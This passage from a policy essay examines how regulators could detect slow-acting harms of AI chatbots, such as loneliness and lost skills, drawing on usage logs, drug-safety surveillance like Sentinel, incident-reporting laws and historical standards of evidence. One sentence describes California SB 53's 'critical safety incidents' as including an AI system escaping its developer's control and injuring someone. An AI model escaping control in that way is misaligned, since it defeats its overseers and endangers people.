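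Public posts may be more useful for showing how people's use of AI is changing. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of a ChatGPT forum in which posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Researchers could have seen this growth almost as it happened. It would have been a good reason to start measuring loneliness that summer, even though it wasn't evidence of harm.

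### Company usage logs

AI companies know how many people use their products and for how long, information that complaints and incident databases lack. They can also search conversations for problems nobody has reported. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, groups conversations with its chatbot Claude by topic so that staff can find unexpected uses. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues calculate that this was about 560,000 people when the company had 800 million users.

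A company can learn little about slow harm from a weekly figure unless it also tracks individuals over time. If the same 560,000 people showed these signs every week, a small group would be in lasting trouble. If they were different people each week, 29 million would be affected over a year, most of them briefly. These situations call for different responses, and companies could tell them apart by checking how many of the people flagged in January were still being flagged in June, without anyone reading the conversations.

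Logs also don't record what happens outside the product. They can show that a programmer asks for help with twice as many tasks as last year, but not whether the programmer could still do those tasks alone. A lonely person who gives up on a companion app stops appearing in its logs, whether they have found friends or got worse.

### Linking use to outcomes: the Sentinel model

Schools, hospitals and employers hold information that logs lack, such as exam results, diagnoses and earnings. In medicine, the US Sentinel system shows how to combine records like these without collecting them in one place. Congress told the FDA in 2007 to build a system that would look for harm instead of waiting for reports. Insurers and healthcare providers keep their patients' records on their own computers, in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends each of them the same program to run, and they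 return the totals. The FDA then knows how many people took a drug as well as how many became ill, so it can calculate a rate.

An early test involved dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010. The FDA soon received many reports of serious bleeding, far more than for warfarin, an older drug with the same risk. Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013) reported in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* that when the agency checked the pilot version of Sentinel, bleeding in the gut or brain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran. Doctors had probably reported more cases with dabigatran because it was new. Withdrawing the drug because of those reports would have meant acting on a false alarm. However, a larger study in 2015, led by David Graham, who had testified about rofecoxib, found that older patients on dabigatran had fewer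 brain bleeds than those on warfarin but more bleeding in the gut.

A similar system for AI would be harder to build because no school or hospital routinely records how much somebody uses a chatbot, whereas insurers' records show which drugs a patient received. Someone would have to match AI companies' logs to outcomes person by person. With users' consent, a statistics office could collect monthly hours of use from the companies and exam results from schools, match them using coded identities, and publish only the average result for each level of use. Linked records like these would show only correlations. Humlum and Vestergaard similarly linked Danish workers' answers about AI to official records of their pay. National registers like Denmark's also suit slow harms better than American insurance records do, because Americans often change insurers, which cuts their records short.

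### What companies must report

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend that companies be required at first to report only narrowly defined, severe events, with less serious harms left to voluntary reporting. They worry that a broad or vague duty would give regulators too many poor reports and discourage companies from taking part. This approach is sensible for sudden accidents, but it leaves slow harms to the voluntary system, where companies have the least reason to report them.

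Current laws have the same gap. The table covers the main European and American laws as of December 2026, and inquiries by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

| Law or inquiry | Start date | What companies must report | Would a gradual decline count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main rules from December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents | Skill: almost certainly not. Wellbeing: only if it amounts to serious harm to health with a likely link to the system |
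| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Serious incidents | As above |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | No |
| California SB 243 | January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 | Number of times a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services | No, unless it leads to a suicidal crisis |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | No |
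| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar to California SB 53 | Almost certainly not |
| FTC inquiries | Under way | Whatever the FTC demands | Only if the FTC asks about it |

**The EU AI Act.** In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk uses such as grading pupils and screening job applicants now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The start date for companies' duties to monitor high-risk systems and report incidents is less clear, because those duties are in separate articles, 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists both articles as applying to AI in some regulated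 products since 2 August 2026. But they apply only to providers of high-risk systems, so they probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

Article 72 will require these providers to collect data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and Article 73 will require them to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's draft guidance on applying this definition (2025) includes significant drops in accuracy among its examples of malfunctions, as Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes. This refers to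 the AI system's accuracy, so colonoscopy software malfunctions if it starts missing growths, but not if doctors who rely on it get worse at finding growths unaided.

A decline in wellbeing is more likely to count, since serious depression is harm to health. But companies have to report an incident only once they establish a link to their system or a reasonable likelihood of one. In the earlier example of a companion app, the chance that the app had caused any particular user's loneliness was only about 4%, so the company could have excellent evidence of harm to thousands of people without a single reportable incident. The Act's list of high-risk uses also doesn't include companionship.

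Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots, must already report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55 of the EU AI Act (quoted by act legal). The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies counts serious harm to mental health, but it also focuses on individual incidents. Even for dramatic events, it can be unclear whether a report is required. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future ones may not be.

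EU law requires medical device manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not individually serious, if the increase could significantly change the balance of benefits and risks. The EU could adopt a similar rule for AI tutors or companion apps, which would cover a gradual trend even when no one could trace a particular case to the product.

**American state laws.** California's SB 53 combines incident reporting with published safety plans and whistleblower protections. Its "critical safety incidents" are events such as an AI system escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A slight decline in reading ability across millions of people would not qualify. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same approach. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on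 Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. An auditor checking whether a company has followed its plan for preventing catastrophes would have no particular reason to examine slow-acting harms such as loneliness.

SB 243 comes closer, because it deals with companion chatbots and their users' mental health. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know are children to take a break. From July 2027 they must also tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Like other counts reported without a number of users, this figure will be hard to interpret. If referrals double, the app may have twice as many users, better detection of suicidal messages, or more people in distress. Requiring companies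 to report total users and hours of use as well would make the figure much more informative with little extra work.

**The Federal Trade Commission.** The FTC can ask companies about slow harms even though no law requires them to report these harms. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It can demand this information for research without suspecting a company of breaking the law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports a separate investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. A company could be guilty of deception if it advertised its chatbot as good for lonely people while holding evidence that it made them lonelier. But an inquiry covers only what officials think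 to ask, when they choose to ask it, so it is a poor substitute for taking the same measurements every year.

### Should companies have to share their data?

The argument for mandatory access is that the evidence is scattered. As Au Yeung and colleagues point out, clinicians see patients but not the workings of the models, developers see conversations but lack clinical knowledge, and regulators have power but little information. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that governments knew little about the harms of social media because nobody required the platforms to monitor or report them. Voluntary sharing also lets a company choose which results the public sees, as Meta did with its experiment on leaving Facebook.

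Privacy is the most serious objection to collecting usage data. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that most disclosures about AI models don't involve personal information, except for detailed usage data. Studies of slow-acting harms need that data. People tell chatbots things they would tell no one else. Rowe and colleagues describe a Reddit user who had discussed intrusive thoughts with a chatbot and was still "terrified" after deleting the account that the conversations would leak. If people expect researchers to read their messages, some will stop seeking help.

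For most studies of slow harm, though, researchers don't need the messages. A monthly record of each consenting user's hours, sorted into broad purposes such as schoolwork or companionship, would usually be enough. Companies could keep these summaries for years while deleting the conversations, and could answer researchers' questions with totals, as Sentinel's partners do. Even the summaries would be sensitive, since a record of nightly use for companionship could embarrass someone, so there would have to be penalties for trying to identify users.

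Large companies already produce much of this information for their own use, as Bommasani and colleagues note, so cost is a weaker objection for them than for small companies and regulators. Gailmard and colleagues compare the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of $10 million with the $4 billion that Anthropic received from Amazon. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users filed a report each year, an agency would have 1.2 million reports to read. Collecting a few standard figures from the largest companies would give the agency more useful information for less work.

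Companies also argue that usage data are trade secrets, and competitors would want figures showing which features keep people talking longest. Bommasani and colleagues suggest giving sensitive commercial information to the government in confidence, which protects the company but prevents outside scientists from checking the conclusions. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a compromise for social media by letting approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study risks, including harm to mental wellbeing. A similar rule for chatbots could protect commercial details while letting researchers publish what they found about users.

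Mandatory access could also backfire, because if companies had to hand over every internal study of harm, their lawyers would have another reason to advise against doing such studies. A law could avoid this by requiring large companies to collect specific data, such as hours of use and answers to a short yearly survey of a random sample of users.

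## Standards of evidence regulators have used

Regulators have never used a single standard for deciding whether evidence justifies action. Under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, officials needed only a "scientific suspicion of risk" to restrict a substance, but its manufacturer had to prove it safe beyond reasonable doubt. When American officials tried to cut workers' exposure to benzene later that decade, the Supreme Court stopped them because they had not shown that the existing limit left a significant risk.

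### A scale from suspicion to proof

David Gee's chapter *More or less precaution?*, in the European Environment Agency's second *Late lessons* volume, ranks standards of evidence in five levels of strength. The table gives an example of each.

| Strength of evidence | Law or practice | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong (90–99%) | Most criminal law | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt |
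| Strong (65–90%) | World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on trade restrictions that protect health | "Sufficient scientific evidence" |
| Moderate (33–65%) | European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle | "Reasonable grounds for concern" |
| Weak (10–33%) | Sweden's 1973 chemicals law | "Scientific suspicion of risk" |
| Very weak (1–10%) | Household fire insurance | A low risk of fire |

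The percentages are Gee's illustrations, and most of the laws contain no numbers. British Nuclear Fuels' 1984 compensation scheme for workers exposed to radiation did use percentages. It paid part of the award when the probability that radiation had caused the illness was between 20% and 50%, and the full award when it was higher.

Gee also puts statistical significance in the top band, which is misleading. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible harms, 100 of which are real, with an 80% chance of detecting each real one and a 5% chance of a false finding for each of the rest. They will report 80 real harms and 45 false ones, so a significant result will be right only 64% of the time, which is moderate evidence on Gee's scale.

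The Commission's communication applies when the science is "insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain" but a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern. Gee complains that it does not explain how those grounds should vary from case to case. It does limit officials, who should keep measures proportionate, examine the costs and benefits, and review their decisions as evidence improves. WTO rules similarly let a country restrict trade provisionally on "available pertinent information" when there is too little scientific evidence for a full assessment. Weaker evidence can therefore justify only a temporary measure.

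People who don't state which standard they are using can draw opposite conclusions from the same study. In May 2010, a 13-country study of mobile phones reported "suggestions" of more brain tumours among the heaviest users, but warned that errors and biases prevented a causal interpretation. On the same day, the BBC reported that there was no proof of a cancer risk, and *The Telegraph* reported that half an hour's use a day increased the risk.

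### Bradford Hill's nine considerations

Scientists often judge whether a link is causal using nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*. Hill did not intend them as a checklist with a pass mark. One of his closest colleagues, quoted by Lucas and McMichael in *Association or causation*, called them an "aid to thought". The table applies them to the warning that chatbots make people lonelier, using the studies described earlier.

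| Consideration | Question | Chatbots and loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the link large? | No. The links are small, and randomised trials have found no clear effect |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Only partly. One year-long study found a link on one measure but not on a broader one |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one particular harm? | No. Loneliness has many causes, and chatbots could have many effects |
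| Temporality | Does the exposure come first? | Unclear. People who feel less connected also turn to chatbots later |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Yes, but people chose how much to use them |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes. Time with a chatbot could replace time with friends |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit other established facts? | Partly. Companions also relieve loneliness for a while |
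| Experiment | Does the harm fall when exposure falls? | No long trial has tested this |
| Analogy | Has something similar done harm? | Perhaps. Leaving social media made people feel slightly better |

This evidence falls well short of showing that chatbots make the typical user lonelier. It is probably enough to support a "scientific suspicion" and therefore to justify further study.

Several of Bradford Hill's nine considerations for judging causation fit this kind of harm poorly. Specificity helped investigators link asbestos to mesothelioma, which has few other causes, but almost nothing that causes loneliness is its only major cause. A dose-response gradient was good evidence in asbestos factories because feeling ill did not make workers breathe more dust. Loneliness, however, may lead people to use chatbots more, which weakens a gradient as evidence and makes it hard to establish whether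 the chatbot use or the loneliness came first.

The strength of an association can also mislead. The companion app in the earlier example raised loneliness from 20% to 20.8%, a relative risk of 1.04. Many ordinary biases could produce a ratio that small, yet a real effect of that size would matter if millions of teenagers used the app. Gee points out that a relative risk of 1.5 can be convincing if several studies find it, as they did for smoking and heart disease. But no number of similar surveys would make 1.04 convincing if they all shared the same bias. For social harms, regulators should therefore give the most weight to randomised experiments.

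Gee argues that when a harm has many causes, meeting Hill's considerations is good evidence of a causal link, but failing to meet them is weak evidence against one. For example, Needleman said he would be suspicious if every study of lead found the same relationship. Gee's argument is a fair warning against dismissing a harm too quickly, but regulators could never clear a product if they gave no weight to negative findings. The trial of warm and cold chatbots ruled out all but a tiny average difference in emotional health over four weeks, which should count against the claim that warmth alone does rapid harm.

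Hill ended his lecture by arguing that the evidence required should depend on how much harm the action would do if it were mistaken. He thought "relatively slight evidence" could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, and "fair evidence" could justify replacing an industrial oil that probably caused cancer. He wanted "very strong evidence" before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home or give up cigarettes, fats and sugar. In a passage that Rosner (2015) quotes, he added that incomplete science does not give people "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have".

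He may have underestimated the harm in his first example. In 1983 the maker of Bendectin, an American drug for morning sickness, stopped selling it after lawsuits claimed it caused birth defects. Later research did not support the claim, but American women had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients. Someone who has never used a companion app could just as easily underestimate the harm of losing one.

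### Leaded petrol: acting without proof of harm

American courts have had to decide how much evidence an agency needs before it acts. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued, arguing that the agency first had to prove actual harm. Two of three appeal judges sided with the companies, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four.

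In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that a law about danger must allow officials to act before anyone is hurt, since a hurricane can endanger a town that escapes undamaged. The court rejected Ethyl's argument that harm had to be at least probable, because danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A small chance of a grave harm could therefore justify regulation, as could a larger chance of a milder one.

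Ethyl also wanted the agency to consider lead from petrol on its own. The court explained that this would make regulation impossible, because if petrol and food each added 30 micrograms of lead to every 100 grams of a person's blood, neither amount alone would be dangerous, but the total of 60 would be. The same problem could arise with AI if a tutor, a homework app and a search engine each slightly reduced how much a child practised reading.

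The judges gave four reasons why certainty was out of reach:

- Cars had been emitting lead at current levels for only 15 to 20 years, not a lifetime.
- Everyone breathed it, so there was no valid control group.
- People also took in lead from other sources.
- Deliberately giving people harmful doses would be unethical.

The first three apply, at least in part, to chatbots. The court still did not let the agency act on "hunches or wild guesses" and required a rational explanation based on the available evidence.

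Another part of the Clean Air Act did require the agency to find actual harm before listing a pollutant for national limits. The court thought this reasonable because listing a pollutant forced every state to meet those limits, with health taking priority over cost. The petrol rule was milder because it reduced lead in stages rather than banning it. Congress had in effect followed Hill's advice by demanding stronger evidence for the more disruptive action.

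In 1977 Congress endorsed the court's approach by amending the Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. The ruling would be harder to repeat today, because the judges gave the agency's reading of the law "great deference", and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

The Act also required the EPA, before banning an additive, to find that its likely replacement would not be equally dangerous. The lead rule was not a ban, so this requirement did not strictly apply. Refiners later adopted the additive MTBE, which reduced smog. McGarity (2019) reports in *MTBE* that tens of thousands of underground tanks had leaked the additive by the end of the 1990s, polluting groundwater. Regulators who restrict an AI product should likewise ask what its users will switch to. Pupils who lose an AI tutor with safeguards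 might go back to an ordinary chatbot that gives them the answers.

### Benzene: a finding of significant risk

Benzene is an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, and heavy exposure causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence about the effects of exposure below the existing limit. One company study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would be expected, but all three of the workers who died had probably worked with other suspect chemicals. The study found no such deaths among workers with much higher benzene exposure.

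OSHA instead followed a general policy of assuming that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and of setting the limit as low as companies could manage without financial ruin. It estimated that the new limit would require $266 million of investment and reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers.

The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's tighter exposure limit in 1980. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the old one "more likely than not" posed a significant risk. Scientists suspected thousands of workplace substances of causing cancer, and he worried that without this requirement OSHA's policy would let it impose enormous costs for little benefit.

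Stevens did not define "significant" precisely. He said a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly would not qualify, but a reasonable person might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. He also said OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. If OSHA was unsure where to set the limit, it could require medical tests for workers exposed to levels below it and tighten the limit later if needed.

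OSHA might have met this standard with the industry's figures. An industry witness estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is one death for every 2,000 workers, or half the risk that Stevens suggested might be significant. But OSHA rejected the estimate and said it could not calculate a better one.

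The vote was five to four, as in the case on lead. Only three of the five justices who voted against OSHA, including Stevens, signed the passage about the burden of proof. Marshall, dissenting with three others, argued that Stevens and the justices who joined him had ignored the law's plain meaning.

The requirement to find a significant risk shaped later decisions. In 1985 OSHA decided that it lacked sufficient evidence of such a risk from dust in cottonseed mills, although according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the medical experts had unanimously recommended health checks for the workers. The courts did not, however, require every rule to be worth its cost. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld limits on cotton dust without requiring OSHA to weigh costs against benefits. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million for benzene in 1987, after new research had allowed it to estimate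 the risk. By then workers had waited nine years for the limit, but the case for it was much stronger.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Both allowed an agency to act on uncertain science, and the EPA had found a "significant risk" from lead. OSHA lost because it had relied on a general assumption instead of making such a finding. It had to show that a significant risk "more likely than not" existed, not that most workers would probably fall ill. An agency applying this test to a chatbot would have to estimate how many users the chatbot harmed and how badly, and explain why that was too much harm, but would not have to show that it harmed most users.

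### What European regulators relied on

Drug regulators can draw on several kinds of evidence when deciding whether to act. Lane, Lynn and Shakir (2018), in *Investigation assessing the publicly available evidence supporting postmarketing withdrawals, revocations and suspensions*, examined 18 medicines that one or more European countries withdrew or suspended for safety reasons between July 2012 and December 2016.

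| Type of evidence | Medicines, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Case reports | 17 |
| Randomised trials | 13 |
| Reviews combining several studies | 13 |
| Animal studies | 13 |
| Epidemiological studies | 8 |

Only one European withdrawal was based on case reports alone, whereas case reports were the best evidence for most of the 462 medicines in the worldwide review. This comparison is not reliable evidence that European standards are stricter, because Lane and colleagues counted published studies as well as those that regulators cited, and excluded studies that found no significant effect. The figure of eight is also doubtful, because the paper's detailed breakdown lists cohort studies, which are only one type of epidemiological study, for ten medicines.

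Regulators took a median of 204.5 days to reach a decision after formally opening a review. The medicines had been on sale for a median of 36.5 years by the time regulators acted. Halving the length of the reviews would therefore have shortened patients' total exposure very little. More of the delay came before the review, when either nobody had noticed the harm or nobody thought the evidence justified a review.

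Brown, Wing and colleagues (2019), in *Use of real-world evidence in postmarketing medicines regulation in the European Union*, looked at 52 reviews of medicines, including those that left the medicine on sale. Reports from patients and doctors helped to trigger half of them. Once a review was under way, regulators gathered much more evidence. They cited randomised trials in 48 cases and observational studies, which follow people without assigning treatments, in 41. They changed the product information in 43 cases but suspended or withdrew the medicine in only 12. Observational studies were more useful than individual reports for harms that take a long time to appear, such as a possible cancer risk from a dental product containing arsenic.

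The reviews suggest that AI regulators could open an inquiry on the basis of complaints alone, then collect better evidence before choosing a remedy. Regulators asked for further studies in 22 of the 52 cases, so they could continue investigating after deciding to change a warning.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof can matter as much as the standard of evidence, because it determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Doubts about safety can keep a new drug off the market, but they usually don't stop a chatbot from staying on sale. The table summarises the main rules in the EU and the United States.

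| Product | Before sale | To restrict it later |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | **EU and US:** the maker must show that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | **EU:** regulators must find that the benefits no longer outweigh the risks. **US:** the FDA must find that the drug is unsafe or that new evidence leaves its safety unproven |
| Chemicals | **EU:** companies must register most chemicals they make or import in quantity, with safety data. **US:** the EPA must assess the risk of each new chemical | **EU:** authorities must show an unacceptable risk, but companies must justify continued use of some especially hazardous chemicals. **US:** the EPA must find an unreasonable risk |
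| Consumer products | **EU:** makers must assess the risks and sell only safe products. **US:** most products need no approval, though some must meet safety standards | **EU:** authorities must find the product dangerous, but may take precautions. **US:** the Consumer Product Safety Commission must generally find an unreasonable risk of injury |
| AI systems | **EU:** providers of high-risk systems will have to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements, often by assessing themselves. **US:** no general federal law requires proof of safety | **EU:** authorities must find a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. **US:** the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that users can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh |

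Testing AI products like medicines would not solve the problem of slow-acting harm. For drugs taken for years to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening, under international guidelines, companies should generally follow at least 100 patients for a year before approval. If none of the 100 suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be about 3%. A similar trial of the AI reading tutor would delay its benefits and still end five years before the first pupils struggled. Makers would need to keep studying their products after release, as European regulators often require for medicines.

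A product's purpose also affects what its maker has to prove. Colonoscopy software counts as a medical device, so its maker needs evidence that it is safe and works. That evidence doesn't normally have to cover whether doctors lose skill after years of using the software. A companion app that makes no medical claims usually avoids medical device rules. The EU bans manipulative AI that causes, or is "reasonably likely" to cause, significant harm, but officials would have to show both the manipulation and the likely harm.

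A new EU directive, which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026, will make it easier for people to sue for compensation. It extends strict product liability to software, including AI. When scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove that a defective product caused an injury, a court can presume the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to disprove it. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so it might help a user whose chatbot contributed to severe depression, but it would do little for someone who had only become lonelier or worse at reading.

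## Deciding how much evidence is enough to act

Courts and legislators have set standards of evidence for whole areas of law, such as fuel additives or workplace chemicals. Someone deciding what to do about a particular AI product only needs to know how probable a harm must be before a particular response is likely to do more good than damage. For decades, weather forecasters and doctors have used a simple rule to decide this.

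### A threshold for each response

Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, explain the rule with the fable. Villagers who run to help the shepherd boy lose some working time, C, whether or not there is a wolf. If they keep working, they lose part of the flock, L, but only if there is a wolf. If the probability of a wolf is p, they lose C by running and an average of pL by staying, so they should run when p is greater than C/L. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply this to weather forecasts. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds 10%.

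For a product, C is the benefit that people lose because of the response, H is the harm that the response averts if the harm is real, and p is the probability that it is real. C and H must be in the same unit, such as years of good health. The response is worth pH − C on average, so a regulator should act when p exceeds C/H. If most users ignore a warning label, its H is small even when the product is dangerous, because the label prevents little of the harm.

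Suppose a regulator suspects that a companion app causes depression. A warning label would put off a few people who would have enjoyed the app safely (C = 1) but would prevent harm if the suspicion is right (H = 20). The regulator should require a label once the probability that the app causes depression passes 1/20, or 5%. Suspending the app would prevent more harm (H = 50) but take it away from everyone who benefits (C = 30), so the threshold is 30/50, or 60%.

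| Probability that the harm is real | Value of a label (20p − 1) | Value of suspension (50p − 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −27.5 |
| 30% | 5 | −15 |
| 60% | 11 | 0 |
| 80% | 15 | 10 |
| 100% | 19 | 20 |

At 30%, the evidence is easily strong enough to justify a label but far too weak to justify a suspension. People who argue about whether there is "enough evidence" that chatbots cause loneliness may agree about the evidence but have different responses in mind.

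Suspension is better than doing nothing above the 60% threshold, but if a label is also available, the regulator has to compare the two. Moving from a label to a suspension gives up 29 more units and averts 30 more, so it makes sense only if the probability of harm is above 29/30, or about 97%. The case for a measure with large losses is much weaker when one with small losses would prevent a good part of the harm.

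Under this rule, a sensible regulator will also raise many false alarms. If 20 products each have a 10% chance of being harmful, labelling them all costs 20 units and averts 40 on average, even though 18 of the labels are unnecessary. But users who see many unnecessary labels may stop reading them, as the villagers stopped listening to the boy who cried wolf. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. If users do stop reading labels, the next one will avert less than 20.

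### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who they affect. If the 30 units are convenience for adults and the 50 are depression among teenagers, the rule still favours leaving the app alone at 59%. Someone who thinks harm to children matters more could count it double, which would raise H to 100 and lower the threshold to 30%. The arithmetic can't justify the doubling, but other people can at least see it and disagree.

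It also treats mistakes as equally easy to undo. A regulator who wrongly suspends an app can usually allow it back a year later, but a child who doesn't learn to read properly at six may struggle for years. This is a reason to act at a lower probability when the harm would be permanent and the response temporary. But false alarms can also be hard to reverse, as they were for Bendectin, which was off the American market for thirty years.

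The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows the true values of C and H. Suppose each estimate could be half or double the true figure. The threshold for requiring a label could then be anywhere from 1.25% to 20%, so a regulator who thinks the probability is about 30% should require a label regardless. The threshold for suspension could be as low as 15%, or so high that even certainty would not justify it. The rule is therefore most useful when C is small. When C is large, its main use may be to show which estimate needs improving.

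### When to wait for a study

A regulator can also wait for better evidence. Suppose the probability is 50% and suspension is the only response available. Suspending the app now is worth 0.5 × 50 − 30 = −5, which is worse than doing nothing. But suppose a one-year study could settle whether the harm is real. If it is, the app will do 10 units of damage during the study, and suspending it afterward will avert the remaining 40. If it isn't, the regulator won't suspend the app. The study is therefore worth 0.5 × (40 − 30) = +5, before subtracting its cost.

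Waiting a year without a study gains nothing, because the probability would still be 50% and suspension would be worth 0.5 × 40 − 30 = −10. A regulator who says "we need more evidence" but doesn't arrange for anyone to collect it is choosing to do nothing, unless someone else is doing the research.

If the study costs 1 unit, it is the best option whenever the probability is between 10% and 72.5%. Below that range the harm is too unlikely to be worth studying, and above it the regulator should suspend the app immediately. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, describes the same three zones for doctors, who can leave a patient alone, order a test or start treatment.

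A study is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, give the example of an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 98% after an abnormal result and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat the patient in either case doesn't need the test. The small loneliness survey described earlier, of 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users, has the same problem. If the probability of harm starts at 50%, a statistically significant rise in loneliness would increase it to about 72%, and a non-significant result would reduce it to about 49%. Neither result would justify a suspension a year from now, which would require a probability of 30/40, or 75%.

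Slow-acting harms make waiting less attractive because good studies of them take so long. In this example, a two-year study would be worthless because the app would have done 20 units of damage by then, and suspending it would prevent another 30 but have drawbacks just as large. A regulator could instead look for an early sign of the harm that researchers can measure within months, or keep a warning label on the app during the research.

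### Why control gets harder

In the example, the cost of suspension stayed at 30 while the regulator waited. In practice it often rises. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes David Collingridge's warning that by the time people see the need to change a technology, change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming". He thought this happened because other things adapt to a technology, so changing it means changing them too.

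A school that has just adopted an AI reading tutor still has its old books and teachers who know how to teach beginners. Ten years later it may have thrown away the books and hired teachers who have never taught reading without the tutor. Suppose that removing the tutor in the first year would do 5 units of harm, and would prevent 60 if the tutor is harmful. Removal is then worthwhile if the probability that the tutor is harmful exceeds about 8%. Five years later, removal would do 30 units of harm and prevent 50, so the probability would have to exceed 60%. If evidence raises the probability from 10% to 50% over those years, removal is justified in the first year but not five years later, even though the evidence of harm is much stronger by then.

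This doesn't mean regulators should remove every new product on a 10% suspicion. In the first year that 10% is little more than a guess, and a slightly lower guess would reverse the decision. Collingridge doubted that anyone could predict a new technology's effects well enough to calculate the best choice, and concentrated on keeping technologies easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect his work to current debates about responsible innovation. Keeping the reading tutor easy to correct could mean storing the books and having every teacher teach one class a year without it. These precautions would take some resources every year, but they would reduce the resources needed to respond to whatever harm turned up later.

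AI risks are likely to be hard to manage. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies have managed risks better when they already understood how the harm came about, even if the technology was new. They have done worse when the risk depended heavily on how people responded to an innovation, or when the technology was a broad, loosely defined capability. Emotional reliance and skill loss depend on how people respond to chatbots, and general-purpose chatbots are a very broad, loosely defined technology.

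### The dispute over how common false alarms are

If most warnings about useful products turned out to be wrong, regulators would need to start by giving any new warning a low probability of being right. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to find out how often regulators had acted against risks that didn't exist. They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the European Environment Agency's second *Late lessons* volume, updates that account.

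A case counted as a false alarm if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk didn't exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
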